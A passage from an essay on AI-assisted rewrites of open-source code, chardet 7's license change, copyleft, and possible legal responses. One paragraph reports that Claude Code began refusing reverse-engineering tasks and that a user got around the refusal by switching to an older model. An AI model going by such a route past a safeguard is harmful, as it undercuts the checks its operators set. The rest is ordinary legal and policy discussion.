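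This is a strong argument against rewriting the Linux kernel, her main example. It is weaker for a small package that rarely changes, and AI may also make the estimated labor cheaper. It also doesn't apply well to chardet 7, because Blanchard replaced the main version and kept its users instead of competing for them. Meeker also thought that nobody would bother to re-engineer permissively licensed software, but Asahi Linux's developers say people did just that to hide where they got the code.

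She is less worried about copyleft than Perens because she thinks it has been declining for two decades, as more developers have chosen permissive licenses and companies have learned to collaborate without the threat of a lawsuit. She thinks the main harm would be to dual licensing, which MySQL pioneered in the 1990s. Under this model, a company releases its program under the GPL and sells a different license to customers who can't comply with the GPL. If a customer can have the program rewritten cheaply, the company has nothing left to sell. But few companies still depend on this model.

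### Lawful rewrites that may still be unfair

Ronacher welcomes the change. He admits that he is "very biased", since he had wanted chardet under a different license for years, and he thinks the GPL's restrictions run against the spirit of sharing. He considers chardet 7 a new program that only carries the old name. But he exaggerates how cleanly Blanchard built it when he says that Blanchard pointed the AI only to the API and the tests.

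Even if Ronacher is right about the law, chardet's earlier contributors could have a fair complaint. They contributed on the understanding that later versions would stay under the LGPL. A rewrite can copy none of their protected expression and still benefit from twenty years of bug reports, test files and trust. Copyright gives them no say in that, but many people would expect a maintainer to consult them before dropping the license they had contributed under.

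Kladaric criticizes Blanchard for keeping the name, but has little sympathy for this complaint when it comes from people who used Blanchard's work for a decade "without lifting a finger". That is a reasonable answer to many of the angry comments on GitHub, but not to Pilgrim, who wrote the first version, or to the contributors who came after him. The LGPL also never required users to contribute in return for its protection.

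Doctorow defends rewriting better by pointing out that free software began with it. GNU/Linux reimplements AT&T's Unix, and free software developers often rewrite each other's programs because they dislike a license. But GNU gave the public a free version of something restricted, whereas MALUS's customers would make restricted versions of free software and might give nothing back. chardet 7 is between the two, because anyone can still use and change it, but companies no longer have to share their improvements. MALUS would therefore treat contributors worse than Blanchard did, even though its procedure looks easier to defend in court.

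### Whether closed programs are equally exposed

Walled Culture argues that AI also makes copyright in commercial software pointless, and gives ArtCraft as its example. If so, copyleft projects would lose some control over their code but gain free replacements for commercial software. Ronacher likewise expects abandoned proprietary programs to come back as open source.

On copyright alone, closed programs may be more exposed to rewrites than open ones, because someone who has never seen the source has a better defense than Blanchard. But the rewriter has much less to work with. An agent can read an open project's code, tests and bug reports, while it has to infer what Photoshop does from documents and experiments, or decompile it. Thomas himself calls his programs "super early alpha". If the important code runs on a company's servers, an outsider can't examine it at all.

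Owners of closed programs also have defenses that copyleft projects usually lack, including patents, large legal budgets and contracts that forbid reverse engineering. AI companies may help them too. Walled Culture quotes reports from around the end of October that Claude Code had begun refusing reverse-engineering tasks when running on Opus 5.5, though one user got around this by switching to an older model. Such restrictions will mostly inconvenience people who use American services, since others can run open-weight models themselves.

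So both sides are exposed to AI rewrites, but not equally in practice. Companies that rewrite other people's software also don't always accept having their own rewritten. Ronacher notes that Vercel, the company behind Next.js, happily reimplemented the command-line program bash but was visibly upset when someone did the same to Next.js.

### Proposed responses

Hatta wants reproducible builds to take over copyleft's role. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. He proposes seven requirements that would extend this to advanced AI systems. Among other things, developers would have to list all training data, make training repeatable, let outsiders verify the result, and log every change a system makes to itself.

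These requirements could help with evidence, though they would not stop anyone from rewriting a library. A complete list of training data would show whether a model had been trained on the original. If the same prompts always produced the same output, a skeptic could also replay a maintainer's session and check that the published transcript was complete. But Blanchard used a closed model, and Hatta accepts that full reproducibility is too expensive to demand of the largest systems for now. Even making a finished model's answers repeatable reduced its throughput by about 61.5% in one early implementation and about 34% in a later one.

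Weinberg suggests that open-source developers learn from open hardware, whose designers publish plans for physical devices. Copyright doesn't cover many functional parts of those devices, so the licenses have limited legal force. The community still works, he says, because its members treat the licenses as signals of expected behavior and shun people who violate their spirit. Such pressure may work on someone like Blanchard, who cares what other developers think and answered his critics with complete transcripts, but probably not on anonymous copiers or a company that pays a service like MALUS to let it ignore the community.

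Ronacher recommends trademarks, which can't prevent a rewrite but can stop it from using the original's name to take over its users. A project could also keep its tests private, as SQLite does with one of its test suites. Without them, an AI would lack a useful guide, but outside contributors would find it harder to check their own changes.

### Whether a new license could bind an independent rewrite

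In a comment on LWN (2026), the programmer dskoll described trying to prevent this kind of "copyright-washing" but knowing of no "legal and effective way" to do it. No copyright license can prevent it, however broadly worded, because a developer who copies nothing protected by copyright doesn't need the license.

Loading source code into a model makes a copy, so a new license could allow copying for every purpose except an AI rewrite, and an owner could then sue over that copy. But an American court might excuse it as fair use, and in the EU a lawful user may study how a program works whatever the license says. Even if the owner won, the finished program would not become a derivative work. The restriction also wouldn't apply to people who worked only from the program's documentation and behavior. And the license probably wouldn't count as open source, because the Open Source Definition doesn't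 allow a license to forbid particular uses.

A contract could go further, since people can promise things that copyright doesn't require. Before downloading the source, a developer might have to agree to put any replacement under the GPL. That promise would bind only those who made it, not someone who got the code from a friend or a mirror site. American courts also disagree about whether to enforce such promises. The court in *ProCD* enforced one, but in 2022 another appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode the website Genius's contract claim against Google over copied song lyrics.

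Copyright owners could control rewrites that copy nothing protected only if legislators extended copyright to what a program does. Weinberg warns against widening software copyright to save open-source licenses, because the first person to write code for a basic task such as sorting numbers could then control every other version for their lifetime plus 70 years. Under such a law, AT&T might have been able to stop GNU.
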